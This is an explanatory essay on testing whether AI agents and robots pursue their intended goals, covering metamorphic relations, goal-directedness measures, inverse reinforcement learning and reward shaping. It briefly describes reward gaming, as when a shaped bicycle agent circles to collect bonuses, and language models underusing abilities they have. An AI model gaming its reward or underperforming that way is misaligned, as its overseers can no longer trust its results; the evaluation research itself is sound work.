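If the old version exceeds the tolerance by 2 km/h and the new one by 5, the pair scores 3.

One test took about two minutes, so trying every combination of road, weather, traffic and edit would have taken far too long. Instead, the program evolved two populations in parallel, one of scenarios and one of edits, and scored each member by its best result with any partner from the other population. It also penalised scenarios that differed too much from about 800 situations recorded on earlier simulated drives. With a limit of 500 simulations, it found more distinct and serious differences between the versions than either random search or an ordinary genetic algorithm.

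If both versions exceed the tolerance by 5 km/h, however, the score is 0. A flaw that survives the update therefore doesn't affect the score, and that would include a mistaken goal. The search also varied the weather, the traffic and the obstacles, but not the car's assigned route. So although the records cover whole journeys, none of the tests checked whether the car would go somewhere else if its destination moved.

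### Finishing the task and how the robot moves

Tests of robots have come closer to that question. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "pick the apple", and produces motor commands for a robot. The usual test checks the end state. In a picking task, for example, the robot must lift the object at least 2 cm and hold it there for five consecutive frames. In *Metamorphic Testing of Vision–Language Action–Enabled Robots*, Valle, Segura and colleagues (2026) compared this check with five metamorphic relations about the path of the robot's hand.

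Three of the relations are invariance relations, which require the robot's path to stay the same when the tester replaces the verb in "pick the apple" with a synonym such as "grab", adds an object that is not in the way, or changes the lighting. The other two are change relations, which require the path to change when the instruction becomes "don't pick the apple" and to shift when the apple moves. Valle and colleagues measured the difference between two paths using the Fréchet distance, which is the length of the shortest leash that would let a person walk along one path and a dog along the other without either turning back.

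They tested five models on two simulated robots and four tasks. They applied all five edits to each of 1,864 successful runs, which gave 9,320 pairs. The table shows how many follow-up tests each check flagged at three thresholds.

| Threshold on the distance between paths | Failed the task check only | Violated the relation only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m | 640 | 3,527 | 3,655 |
| 0.2 m | 1,776 | 1,991 | 2,519 |
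| 0.3 m | 2,877 | 882 | 1,418 |

The task check flagged the same 4,295 runs in every row, or 46% of the total. Violations of the relations fell from 77% of pairs to 48% and then 25%, but these overall rates mostly reflect the choice of threshold. Valle and colleagues had set their thresholds at about the 20th, 50th and 80th percentiles of the distances in a preliminary analysis. For an invariance relation, a threshold at the 20th percentile automatically counts about 80% of pairs as violations.

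At the middle threshold, the relations flagged 1,991 runs in which the robot finished its task and passed 1,776 in which it did not. Two experts watched videos of 192 failures, half of them caught by each check. The task check had mostly caught unfinished tasks and steps in the wrong order, while the relations more often caught detours, shaky movements and collisions.

The hypothesis that the robot is trying to get the apple predicts where its hand should end up but not the path it takes, so these verdicts deserve different weight. Adding an irrelevant object produced the highest violation rate in 14 of the 20 combinations of model and task, even at the loosest threshold. But the new object stood only 10 cm from the target, and a robot that goes round it and still picks up the apple gives no reason to doubt its goal. A run that fails the task check is more relevant, but it may only show a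 weak grip. The researchers also used only successful runs as source tests, so a robot that succeeds only some of the time would fail some follow-up tests even if nothing were changed.

Moving the apple is the robot's version of moving the coin in CoinRun, with the addition that the size of the response matters. If the apple moves by Δp and the distance between the two paths is d, the relation is

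α‖Δp‖ ≤ d ≤ β‖Δp‖,

where α and β set the smallest and largest acceptable response. But d has no direction. A robot whose hand goes 10 cm to the left when the apple has moved 10 cm to the right can satisfy the relation. The negated instruction has a similar gap, because a robot that picks up the apple by a roundabout route has changed its path enough to pass. In both cases the tester has to look at where the run ends as well: the hand should arrive at the apple's new position, and after "don't pick the apple" the apple should still be on the table.

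### Whether the robot knows where things are

A robot that reaches for the wrong place may be pursuing a different goal, or it may have misjudged where the object is. *MetaSpace* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested spatial judgement separately. It asked six multimodal language models about directions, distances and sizes in images from 158 recorded runs of a simulated household robot, robotic arm and drone. A logic program then checked whether the answers were consistent with each other.

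Three of the six relations are logical. If B is east of A, then A must be west of B. Directions must also combine consistently across several objects, and no object can lie in two different directions from another. The other three come from geometry. The direct distance between two points cannot exceed the distance by way of a third, an object twice as far away should look half as large, and the ratio between the sizes of two objects should stay the same from one picture to the next. The last two relations allow errors of 10% and 5%, limits based on the accuracy of five human volunteers.

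Each of the six models answered 30,300 test cases. The score is the share of cases without a violation, averaged over the abilities tested. The models scored between 0.44 and 0.52, with GPT-5 the highest, while the volunteers, who answered a tenth of the cases, scored 0.96. The models did worst on directions, with scores below 0.38, while most of their scores for distance and size were above 0.5. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, so these scores are a poor guide to newer systems.

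The rule for adding directions treats "east" followed by "north" as "northeast", which is not always right. If B lies 10 m east of A and C lies 1 m north of B, then C is less than 6 degrees off due east of A, and a careful observer would call that east. The same program checked the volunteers' answers, so their high score suggests that such cases are rare.

Xu and colleagues also compared MetaSpace with five existing benchmarks on the same recorded runs. Independent reviewers judged that 1,080 of the detected errors could harm a robot's performance, now or in a similar situation. MetaSpace had found 988 of them, and a benchmark that checks only whether the agent completes its task had found 35. Such a benchmark can miss errors because an agent can misjudge a distance, correct itself after a few extra moves and still arrive. The comparison leaves out any error that all the methods missed,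 so MetaSpace probably found a smaller share of all harmful errors than the 91.5% these figures imply.

The tests missed false answers that agreed with one another. For example, a model that always swaps left and right will say that A is to the left of B and B is to the right of A when the reverse is true, and it will pass the symmetry test every time. A robot acting on such answers would reach to the wrong side of the table for an apple, and a tester who saw that its answers were consistent might conclude that its goal was something other than the apple.

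## Stating the goal to be tested and the rival explanations

"The robot wants the apple" is too vague to test. If the robot pushes the apple to the edge of the table and stops, whether this counts against the claim depends on what the speaker meant by "wants". Before choosing any edits, the tester has to turn the claim into a goal hypothesis that some possible result would contradict, by naming the outcome, the range of environments in which the claim should hold, and the abilities the agent needs to act on the goal there. If the outcome is vague, a robot that only touches the apple might count as a success. The tester can also explain away any failure by calling the new environment too strange or the robot too clumsy, unless the range and the abilities are already fixed.

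### Five candidates on a small grid

An agent starts at column 1, row 3 of an open grid with five columns and five rows. The goal and a lamp are both at column 5, row 3. At each step the agent tries to move one square up, down, left or right, and it stays where it is if the outer edge blocks the move. The run ends when the agent reaches the goal or runs out of time.

The tester watches the agent go straight to the goal in four moves, and no other route is as short. But four quite different rules produce this path, and a fifth produces it occasionally.

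| Candidate | How it picks its moves | What it has to detect |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-seeker | Takes a shortest route to the goal | Its own position, the goal, any obstacles |
| Replayer | Goes right four times, then stops | Nothing |
| Always-right agent | Goes right at every step | Nothing |
| Lamp-follower | Takes a shortest route to the lamp | Its own position, the lamp, any obstacles |
| Random walker | Picks one of the four directions at random | Nothing |

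The random walker makes these four moves with probability (1/4)⁴, or 1 in 256, so one successful run makes it an unlikely explanation, unless the tester picked that run out of hundreds. The run does not distinguish among the other four explanations. The CoinRun agent behaved much like the always-right agent.

One possible goal hypothesis for this agent is that it takes a shortest route to the goal on any open 5-by-5 grid, wherever the start, the goal and the lamp are, provided that it can detect the goal without the lamp and can move in all four directions. This hypothesis is easy to contradict. If the goal is at column 3, row 5 and the agent still goes to column 5, row 3, either the hypothesis is false or the agent lacks one of the abilities. The tester should check the abilities separately, since the original run doesn't show that the agent can move up or down. A weaker hypothesis, that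 the agent reaches the goal within 20 moves, would allow detours but be harder to refute.

### How well a goal predicts behaviour

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a numerical measure of how far an agent pursues a given goal, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that ascribing goals to a system is justified when doing so helps to predict what the system will do. MEG compares predictions of an agent's actions that assume it pursues a given utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, with random guesses.

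Assuming a goal doesn't yield a prediction by itself, because an agent may pursue the goal badly. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider a family of policies, one for each level of competence. Each is as random as it can be while still achieving a certain average utility. For a single decision, such a policy has the form

π_β(a | s) = exp(β · E[U | a, s]) / Σ_a′ exp(β · E[U | a′, s]).

With β = 0 the policy is random, and as β grows it picks the best action more and more reliably. (In tasks with several steps, the formula also takes account of what the agent can expect later.) The score of the agent's actual policy π is

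MEG_U(π) = max_β E_π[ Σₜ ( ln π_β(aₜ | sₜ) − ln(1/|A|) ) ],

where |A| is the number of available actions. The first logarithm measures how well the goal predicts each action, and the second how well a random guess does.

Their example is a mouse with a piece of cheese to its left or its right. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1, and the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best-fitting policy has β = ln 2 and also goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, so the score is

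0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 ≈ −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.

A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions, and a mouse that chooses at random scores 0. Because β can be negative, a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because neither behaviour is likely to be an accident, but a tester also has to check whether the agent is seeking the outcome or avoiding it.

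On the 5-by-5 grid, suppose the utility is 1 if the agent is on the goal square after four moves and 0 otherwise. The goal-seeker, the replayer, the always-right agent and the lamp-follower all go right at each step, the only move that can still lead to the goal in time. Each gets a MEG score of 4 ln 4 ≈ 5.55, the maximum for four choices among four actions. All four scores stay the same if the utility function instead rewards reaching the lamp or any square in the right-hand column. MEG distinguishes these agents from the random walker but not from one another.

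MEG measures how well a goal predicts an agent's behaviour, but only in the situations the agent actually meets. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that interventions might distinguish true goals from spurious ones, because only the true goal would still predict the behaviour. They leave the idea to future work, and a metamorphic test is a way to carry it out.

Their experiments also show why the outcome needs careful wording. On a simulated grid with a cliff along one edge, they widened the goal from one square to as many as four and measured agents that pursued it optimally. The score for the official goal fell as the goal became easier to reach, because success was weaker evidence of trying. But when the program could search for the utility function that best fitted the behaviour, the score stayed high, because the agents always went to the nearest goal squares and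 so looked strongly directed at a narrower goal than the one they were optimising. Any agent that acts without randomness gets a perfect score if the "outcome" is its own actions, so an agent that always moves right would have the goal of going right. To be worth testing, the outcome has to be a state of the world that the agent could reach in more than one way.

### Whether the agent uses the abilities it has

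A mouse that often misses the cheese may have a poor sense of smell. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate ability from effort by asking how fully a model uses the abilities it has shown elsewhere. Their score is

GD = (E[R_π] − E[R_π₀]) / (E[R_π*] − E[R_π₀]),

where R_π is the agent's result on the task, R_π₀ is the result of acting at random, and R_π* is the best result possible for an agent with the same abilities. A score of 1 means that the agent makes full use of its abilities, and 0 means that it does no better than chance. An unskilled agent can still score 1 if it does its best.

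The tasks take place in a text-based world with three to five blocks, each 5 to 10 cm high. In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but each measurement has a random error of about 10% of the height, so a good estimate takes several. The researchers first had the model only measure blocks and recorded its errors. They then simulated an agent that makes errors of the same size and stacks the two blocks that seem tallest. The model's score is its improvement over random choice divided by the simulated agent's improvement. Two randomly chosen blocks make a tower that averages 15 cm, so if the simulated agent averages 17 cm and the model 16.5 cm, the model scores 1.5/2 = 0.75.

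| Task | What the model had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest two-block tower | No model clearly reached a full score |
| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible | Several models reached a full score |
| Plan and execute | Find such a division and build it, with disruptions | Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored very high |
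| Combined | The same, but measure the blocks first | No model clearly reached a full score |

The disruptions were a 20% chance that a random action would replace the chosen one and a 20% chance that an irrelevant Wikipedia passage would appear. Everitt and colleagues ran eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, 30 times for each combination of task and number of blocks. All eight measured each block fewer times when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and started building anyway. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but they still fell well short of what its measuring skill allowed.

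The models ranked in roughly the same order on every task, which suggests that the score reflects something stable about them, at least in this one setting. The researchers assume that a model tries its hardest on the short subtasks. If it holds back there too, they underestimate its ability and the score is too high. They also left out reasoning models, which kept inventing the environment's replies. The eight models they tested are now old, all dating from early 2025 or before.

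Later work has found similar gaps between ability and action. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes models that can state the turn-taking solution to a coordination game, or predict an opponent's next move, but fail to act on that knowledge. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models tended to choose, work harder on, and do better at the tasks they rated as more motivating. It suggests that some apparent limits on ability are really a lack of effort, but this is still a hypothesis. The correlation could also arise if models give high ratings to tasks they are good at.

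Other failures do look like a lack of ability. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, the model GPT-OSS-20B chose worse moves as the grids got larger and had more walls. When the researchers hid parts of the grid, even the stronger GPT-5.1-Thinking retraced its steps and walked towards dead ends it had already seen. The researchers could not tell whether the models were unable to reach the goal or were not pursuing it in these tests, so they kept to fully visible grids. On those grids, probes of the model's internal states suggested that many wrong moves would have been right if the grid had matched the model's representation of it.

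On the 5-by-5 grid, the capability score has the same limitation as MEG. The replayer does as well as any agent could, so it scores 1 for pursuing the goal. The method is more useful for testing the abilities that a goal hypothesis presupposes. For instance, before moving the goal to another row, the tester can check whether the agent can move up and down when that is its only task.

### The case against reading goals from behaviour

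Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Several of their objections use the example of a mouse on a grid. If there is no cheese on the grid, no route is better than any other, and a mouse looking for cheese is indistinguishable from one that is wandering. If a black hole replaces the cheese, every route ends in the hole, so a mouse moving at random reaches it as reliably as one trying to reach it.

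These cases are a problem for a general definition of goal-directedness, but a tester can exclude them by restricting the range of environments. If the agent's choices don't affect the outcome in an environment, testing there cannot show whether the agent is pursuing that outcome.

The objection about granularity is harder to answer. A mouse that goes for a piece of cheese may want that piece, any piece, or just to stop being hungry. Its behaviour so far may not show whether cream cheese would do, or whether it would still go for the cheese if it could eat it only tomorrow. Whatever description of the goal the tester chooses, the tester can always add another condition that fits the behaviour so far equally well.

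Goals are also harder to infer when other agents are present. If two mice share a grid, one that walks away from the cheese may be bad at smelling it or may be trying to mislead its competitor. To tell which, the observer has to model what each mouse expects the other to do, and exact calculations quickly become impractical. A tester can avoid this by scripting the second mouse, but then the result applies only to grids with a scripted mouse.

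Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a goal-directedness score describes how well researchers' model of a system fits it, not a property of the system itself. They would rather watch how behaviour unfolds in realistic simulations under varying constraints, which is close to what a metamorphic tester does. They are also "amenable" to treating goal measures as useful heuristics if researchers make their assumptions prominent and use the measures only where they suit the setting, and a tester can accept both conditions.

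### How far behaviour can identify a goal

Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour. In any single environment, many reward functions fit the same behaviour. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) pointed out that some of this ambiguity is harmless. Adding the same amount to every reward, or multiplying all rewards by the same positive number, doesn't change what the agent should do in any environment. A reward function that is the same everywhere is a special case that no experiment can exclude, because an agent with that reward function is indifferent to everything and any behaviour is consistent with it.

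The rest of the ambiguity comes from having too few experiments. In one example, an agent on a walled grid always takes a shortest route to a square x. It may be that only x is rewarding, or that a square y along the way also gives a smaller reward. Rearranging the walls shows that y is rewarding too, because the agent goes to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4.

Amin and Singh proved that an experimenter who can build any environment can recover the rewards of d states to within ε, on a scale from 0 to 1, using a number of experiments that grows only in proportion to log(d/ε). The experimenter first pairs off the states and lets the agent choose within each pair, then repeats this with the chosen states, halving the number of candidates each time until only the best state remains. The experimenter finds the worst state the same way. In every other state, the agent then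 chooses between staying put and a gamble between the best and worst states, and the experimenter adjusts the odds until the agent is nearly indifferent. For the 25 squares of the small grid and a precision of 0.01, this takes about 17 experiments: five to find the best square, five for the worst, and seven rounds of gambles.

Real testers cannot send an agent from any square to any other at will, so Amin and Singh also simulated 10-by-10 mazes in which the experimenter could only move walls. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. Estimates of these values improved with more edits to the maze and with better-chosen ones. With a single maze, the best estimate was off by more than 5 on at least one square. After 25 mazes, each chosen to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible, the largest error averaged 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better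 of two methods that picked mazes at random.

All this assumes that the agent acts optimally, understands each new environment and keeps the same rewards throughout, which is unlikely to hold for agents built on language models. It also assumes that the agent has a reward function. The replayer doesn't have one, unless we count a constant reward, under which all behaviour is optimal. A tester who only asks which reward function the agent has will therefore not consider that it might be a replayer.

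Behaviour also depends on what the agent believes. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) imagine a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and whose goal is for as many patients as possible to recover. It has learned exactly how well each treatment works. They then consider which treatment it would choose for patients on a second drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level.

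In the original population, 40% of patients already have that level. Treatment 1 cures all of them and treatment 0 cures half, which gives treatment 1 an advantage of 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2. For the other 60%, the AI's behaviour reveals nothing about what it expects once the drug has changed their blood pressure. They could add up to 0.6 to the advantage or take up to 0.6 away, so

−0.4 ≤ advantage of treatment 1, in the AI's view ≤ 0.8.

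The interval includes both positive and negative values, so even an observer who knows the AI's goal and has perfect data on its past choices cannot rule out either treatment.

Bellot and colleagues prove that the interval narrows when the new condition was common in the original environment, or when the observer has seen the agent in several related environments. But if the agent learns only that something has changed, not how, the observer can rule out nothing from its past behaviour. This gives testers a reason to make edits that the agent can see and understand. A hidden edit may show how the agent copes with surprise, but testers can't use the goal hypothesis to make a firm prediction about the agent's response.

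If the AI is pursuing a stand-in for recovery, the observer needs some idea of how the two are related. If the stand-in is present in at least 90% of the cases where patients recover, the interval widens to between −0.64 and 0.82. With no assumption about the stand-in, the interval runs from −1 to 1, which is uninformative.

### Comparing named rivals

These results show that a tester can't infer an agent's goal from its behaviour without making assumptions. The tester can still ask which of several named candidates best predicts what the agent does across a stated range of environments. Answering this narrower question doesn't require a theory of what a goal is.

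In the four-move run on the small grid, the goal-seeker makes the observed moves with probability 1 and the random walker with probability 1/256, so the run favours the goal-seeker by 256 to 1. The natural logarithm of 256 is 5.55, the same as the MEG score, because MEG in effect compares a goal with a single rival, random behaviour. The lamp-follower also makes these moves with probability 1, so the run can't distinguish it from the goal-seeker. To tell them apart, the tester needs an edit that would make them take different paths, such as moving the lamp and leaving the goal where it is.

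How specifically the tester should describe the goal depends on what they need to know. If it matters whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese or any piece, the tester lists both as candidates and swaps the cheese for another piece. Otherwise, the tester words the outcome broadly enough to cover both. The tester doesn't need to choose between two descriptions that predict the same behaviour in every environment in the range, though their predictions may differ if someone later uses the agent outside that range.

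The weak point is the list of rivals, which may be incomplete. The five candidates leave out an agent that heads for the square directly opposite its start, though it would also reach the goal in four moves. Eliminating the four rivals would leave the goal-seeker as the best explanation on the list, but this sixth agent might explain the results just as well. A tester can find more rivals by looking for whatever has always accompanied the goal in training and in the source tests, such as a place, a visible cue, a sequence of actions or, for a language model, a phrase in the instructions or the approval of a grader.

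It also helps to write down the hypothesis and its rivals before running the follow-up tests. Otherwise, when the agent misses a goal that has no lamp on it, the tester may decide that the agent's goal was "to reach the goal when there is a lamp there". That may be true, but it is a new hypothesis, and the run that suggested it cannot count as a test of it.

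## Edits that should leave a goal-pursuing agent's behaviour unchanged

An edit that leaves the goal unchanged can still provide evidence against a goal hypothesis. If the tester turns the whole small grid on its side, or moves only the lamp, an agent that seeks the goal can still reach it in four moves, but some rival agents will miss it. Each of these invariance relations has a short proof, and the tester can use the proof's assumptions to see where the relation stops holding.

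### Turning and mirroring the environment

Let g be an edit that relabels states and actions one for one, so that state s becomes gs and action a becomes ga. A quarter turn of the grid anticlockwise, for example, sends each square to another square and "right" to "up". The edit is a symmetry if it preserves the transitions and the rewards:

T(gs′ | gs, ga) = T(s′ | s, a) and R(gs, ga, gs′) = R(s, a, s′).

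For any policy π, let gπ be its counterpart, which takes action ga in state gs with the same probability as π takes a in s. A run s₀, a₀, s₁, … under π has the same probability as the run gs₀, ga₀, gs₁, … under gπ, because both probabilities are products of the same factors. The two runs earn the same rewards, so the two policies have the same value. Since g is reversible, every policy in the edited environment is the counterpart of some policy in the original, so gπ is optimal exactly when π is.

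*SO(2)-Equivariant Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states the result as π*(gs) = gπ*(s), where π* is the optimal policy. A tester can't always require this when several actions are equally good. Suppose the agent starts at column 1, row 1 (counting rows from the bottom) and the goal is at column 3, row 3. The agent needs two moves right and two up, in any order, so there are six shortest routes. Mirroring the grid in the diagonal through the start and the goal swaps right and up but leaves the layout unchanged, so a deterministic agent will take the same route again. Mirroring a route changes its first move, so no deterministic agent can satisfy a relation that requires the mirrored route. The tester should compare whether the agent reached the goal and how many moves it took, and compare exact routes only when there is a single shortest one.

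The relation fails if the edit isn't a symmetry of the environment. Turning a CoinRun level upside down isn't a symmetry, because the player still falls downwards. Symmetries can also be hard to find in an unfamiliar environment, so it is easier to design one with a symmetry in mind. *Learning Symmetric Embeddings for Equivariant World Models* (2022) cites a proof that finding the exact symmetries of a Markov decision process is as hard as deciding whether two graphs are identical apart from their labels, a problem with no known fast solution.

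The proof also covers only optimal policies, and an imperfect agent may find one orientation harder than another. A language model reads a grid as lines of text, where neighbours in a row are side by side and neighbours in a column are a line apart, so a quarter turn changes which neighbours are side by side in the text.

Swapping the start and the goal needs its own argument because it changes which square carries the reward. If the agent can undo every move, it can walk any route backwards, so the shortest route is equally long in both directions. If some moves can't be undone, the two lengths may differ. Suppose a wall fills column 3 of the small grid except for an ordinary gap in row 5 and a gate in row 3 that opens only from left to right. Going from column 1, row 3 to column 5, row 3 takes four moves, but the way back goes through row 5 and takes eight. If a locked door separates the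 start from the goal and the key is on the agent's side, the swap leaves the agent shut in without the key.

### Changing what doesn't matter

Recolouring the walls and moving the lamp alone need another kind of argument. Split the state into two parts, x and z, where x holds the positions of the agent, the walls and the goal, and z holds everything else, such as the lamp's position. Then z is irrelevant if neither the next x nor the reward depends on it. In that case, the best return the agent can get satisfies

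V(x) = maxₐ Σ_x′ P(x′ | x, a) · [ R(x, a, x′) + γV(x′) ].

This is the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state in terms of the values of the states that can follow it. It has only one solution when γ is below 1, and z doesn't appear in it, so changing z cannot change which actions are best.

In the terms of *Sample Complexity of Equivariant Reinforcement Learning* (2026), leaving out z is an MDP homomorphism, a map from one decision process to a simpler one that keeps its structure. *MDP Homomorphic Networks* (2020) notes that an optimal policy for the simpler process is also optimal in the original. However, an optimal policy in the original may still depend on z. An agent with six equally short routes can choose the one that passes the lamp and still act optimally, so here too the tester should compare success and cost.

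A feature that looks irrelevant can still affect how an agent should pursue its goal. The lamp may stand in the way, or the agent may need its light to see the goal. If the agent can't see the goal, but the lamp has always stood next to it, going to the lamp is the sensible way to look for the goal. The goal hypothesis for the small grid therefore required that the agent could detect the goal without the lamp.

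The table shows three edits to the original four-move run along the middle row. The relation holds if the agent reaches the goal as often, and in as few moves, as before. The table's last row is for the agent that heads for the square opposite its start.

| Candidate | Quarter turn of the whole layout | Lamp alone moves to column 3, row 5 | New colour for the outer edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-seeker | holds | holds | holds |
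| Replayer | violated | holds | holds |
| Always-right agent | violated | holds | holds |
| Lamp-follower | holds | violated | holds |
| Random walker | holds | holds | holds |
| Opposite-square agent | holds | holds | holds |

The quarter turn puts the start at the bottom of column 3 and the goal at the top. The replayer and the always-right agent fail because they still go right and get stuck in the corner. The lamp-follower passes because the lamp turns with the goal, so the second edit is needed to expose it. Recolouring the edge exposes none of the six agents because none of them uses colour. It would be worth doing only if the list included a rival that did. Flipping the grid from top to bottom would also be useless, because everything is on the middle row and would stay in place.

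The random walker passes every test because it does equally badly each time, so the tester also has to require a good success rate in the source tests. The opposite-square agent passes all three tests and succeeds every time, so the tester needs an edit that moves only the goal to expose it.

### A language model in mazes

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Raghu Arghal and colleagues tried both kinds of relation on GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small language model that OpenAI has released for anyone to run. The model saw the whole grid as text, with one symbol per square, and chose one move at a time. It was told to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. The grids came in five sizes, from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15, and six wall densities, from an open floor to a maze without loops. There were ten grids for each combination of size and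 density, 300 in all, and the model ran ten times on each. Each run was limited to one and a half times as many moves as the shortest route needed.

All the model's moves were optimal on open floors, but only about two-thirds were optimal in the densest mazes, so the task was hard enough for the effect of a harmful edit to show. The researchers then reflected each grid, rotated it by 90 degrees, transposed it (exchanging rows and columns) or swapped the start and the goal, and compared each grid with its edited version.

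| Edit | Success rate: p-value | Success rate: effect size | Share of optimal moves: p-value | Share of optimal moves: effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection | 0.582 | 0.059 | 0.784 | 0.022 |
| Rotation | 0.311 | 0.103 | 0.838 | 0.016 |
| Start–goal swap | 0.391 | 0.085 | 0.179 | 0.109 |
| Transposition | 0.949 | 0.006 | 0.602 | 0.042 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the edit had no effect. None of the p-values is near the usual threshold of 0.05, but that does not prove that the edits had no effect. The swap was a fair test of route length because the model could undo every move on these grids. The swap can still change the difficulty in other ways, such as by putting the dead ends near the start instead of the goal.

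Arghal and colleagues conclude that the model responded to what mattered for the task and not to incidental features of the layout. That seems right, but a model that solves hundreds of random grids was never likely to be replaying a fixed sequence of moves or always moving right. The edits mainly ruled out large but less extreme biases, such as planning much better along rows than along columns.

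The model did less well with irrelevant objects. In the mazes without a door, it fetched the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. But only about 3% of its moves were non-optimal, and a random wrong turn would often lead towards the key too. The model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs.

The researchers suspect that the model learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games. The instructions may also have contributed. These explained keys and doors at length, gave an example with both, and stressed that the agent must fetch the key before opening a door. The model got these instructions even when there was no door. A tester could separate the two explanations by cutting the lines about keys and doors.

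In another test, the grid had two equally short routes, one of them with a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. This doesn't count against the goal hypothesis, because the agent loses nothing by taking that route. It may not show a preference for keys either, since the paper doesn't report how often the model took the same route on a matching grid without the key. The model succeeded in 71.4% of runs on the grid with the key and 75.5% on the grid without it, but with about 100 runs on each, that difference could easily be chance.

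To find out why the model made wrong moves, the researchers trained probes, small classifiers that predict what is on a square from the square's coordinates and the network's internal activity. The best probe was right about 70% of the time. On average, it placed the agent and the goal less than two squares from their true positions, even on the largest grids, but it identified walls poorly. The researchers then worked out the best moves on the probe's map. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on this map, which suggests that the model was often heading for the goal using an inaccurate representation of the layout.

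That figure probably overstates how well the decoded grid explains the model's wrong moves. A wrong move can be optimal on any inaccurate map by chance, and in the densest mazes, where at most three wrong moves are possible, the share was only 37%. The real grid also predicted the model's behaviour better overall. Averaged over the five grid sizes, about 87% of moves were optimal on the real grid and 82.5% on the decoded one.

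The probes also picked up traces of a plan. A probe could predict the model's next move 41.5% of the time before the model had written out its reasoning and 66.5% of the time afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing. Over the same interval, accuracy at decoding the map fell from 75% to 60%.

Information can be read from a network even if the network doesn't use it, so the team copied internal activity from a run on one grid into a run on another where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Copying a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts, while copying all the layers always did. But copying all the layers is almost the same as showing the model the other grid, so it reveals little about where the map is or whether the model relies on it.

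### Rescoring the reward

An agent's behaviour should also survive some changes to its reward. Doubling every reward obviously leaves the best policy as it was. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a much larger family of harmless changes. Give each state s any number Φ(s), called its potential, and add to the reward for each step

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

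Over a run of T steps, the potential of every state along the way enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the two cancel. As *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) sets out, the return G then becomes

G′ = G + γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

The agent doesn't choose its starting state, so the last term is the same for every policy. In a run that never ends, the middle term vanishes if γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. In a run that ends, it is zero if the final states have zero potential. Every policy's value then shifts by the same amount, so the best policy remains the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward, apart from rescaling, can change the best policy in some environment.

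Their theorem explains a well-known mistake, which is to reward progress towards a goal without penalising moves away from it. In 1998, two researchers rewarded a bicycle-riding agent this way and found that it circled its starting point. Klassen's lecture slides on the theorem, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), describe a bicycle that has to ride along a row of positions to a goal. Each move has a reward of −1, and arriving has a reward of 100. If the designer adds 3 for every move towards the goal, a move forward gives 2 and a move back gives −1. Each round trip then gives 1, so the bicycle does better by riding back and forth forever than by arriving. If the potential instead rises by 3 at each position, a move back gives −4 and a round trip gives −2, the same as without the bonus. Single moves can still receive extra reward, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward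 Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, but no policy gains extra reward by going in circles.

Adding a constant bonus to every step can change which behaviour is best if the agent can affect how long a run lasts. Amin and Singh counted this edit as harmless, and in runs that never end it is, because every policy collects the same extra amount. On the small grid, however, the run ends at the goal. Suppose reaching the goal gives a reward of 10, each move gives −1, rewards are undiscounted and the limit is 20 moves. Going straight to the goal in 4 moves earns 10 − 4 = 6, and wandering until the last move before reaching it earns 10 − 20 = −10. If the tester adds 2 to every step, the direct route earns 14 and the slow one 30, so an agent that still goes straight to the goal is no longer maximising its reward.

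Time limits can also cause a potential to change the agent's best behaviour. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) stresses that all terminal states must have zero potential. With the original rewards and the lamp at column 3, row 5, suppose the lamp's square has a potential of 30 and every other square has 0. An agent that goes to the lamp and pushes against the edge until time runs out earns 30 − 20 = 10, more than the 6 for reaching the goal. Treating running out of time as a terminal state with zero potential fixes this, because the last step then subtracts the 30. Specialists get these conditions wrong too. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) reports that a method for making any extra reward harmless was found, seven years later, to change the best policy in some cases.

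Rescoring has no effect on an agent whose policy is fixed and which receives no more rewards. The tester can train a second agent on the rescored rewards and compare the two, but the theorem guarantees only that the best policy stays the same. Potentials also affect how quickly an agent learns, so two partly trained agents may differ for that reason alone. With a language model, the tester can put the scoring rule in the instructions and rewrite it, though the model may then fail the test because of arithmetic errors.

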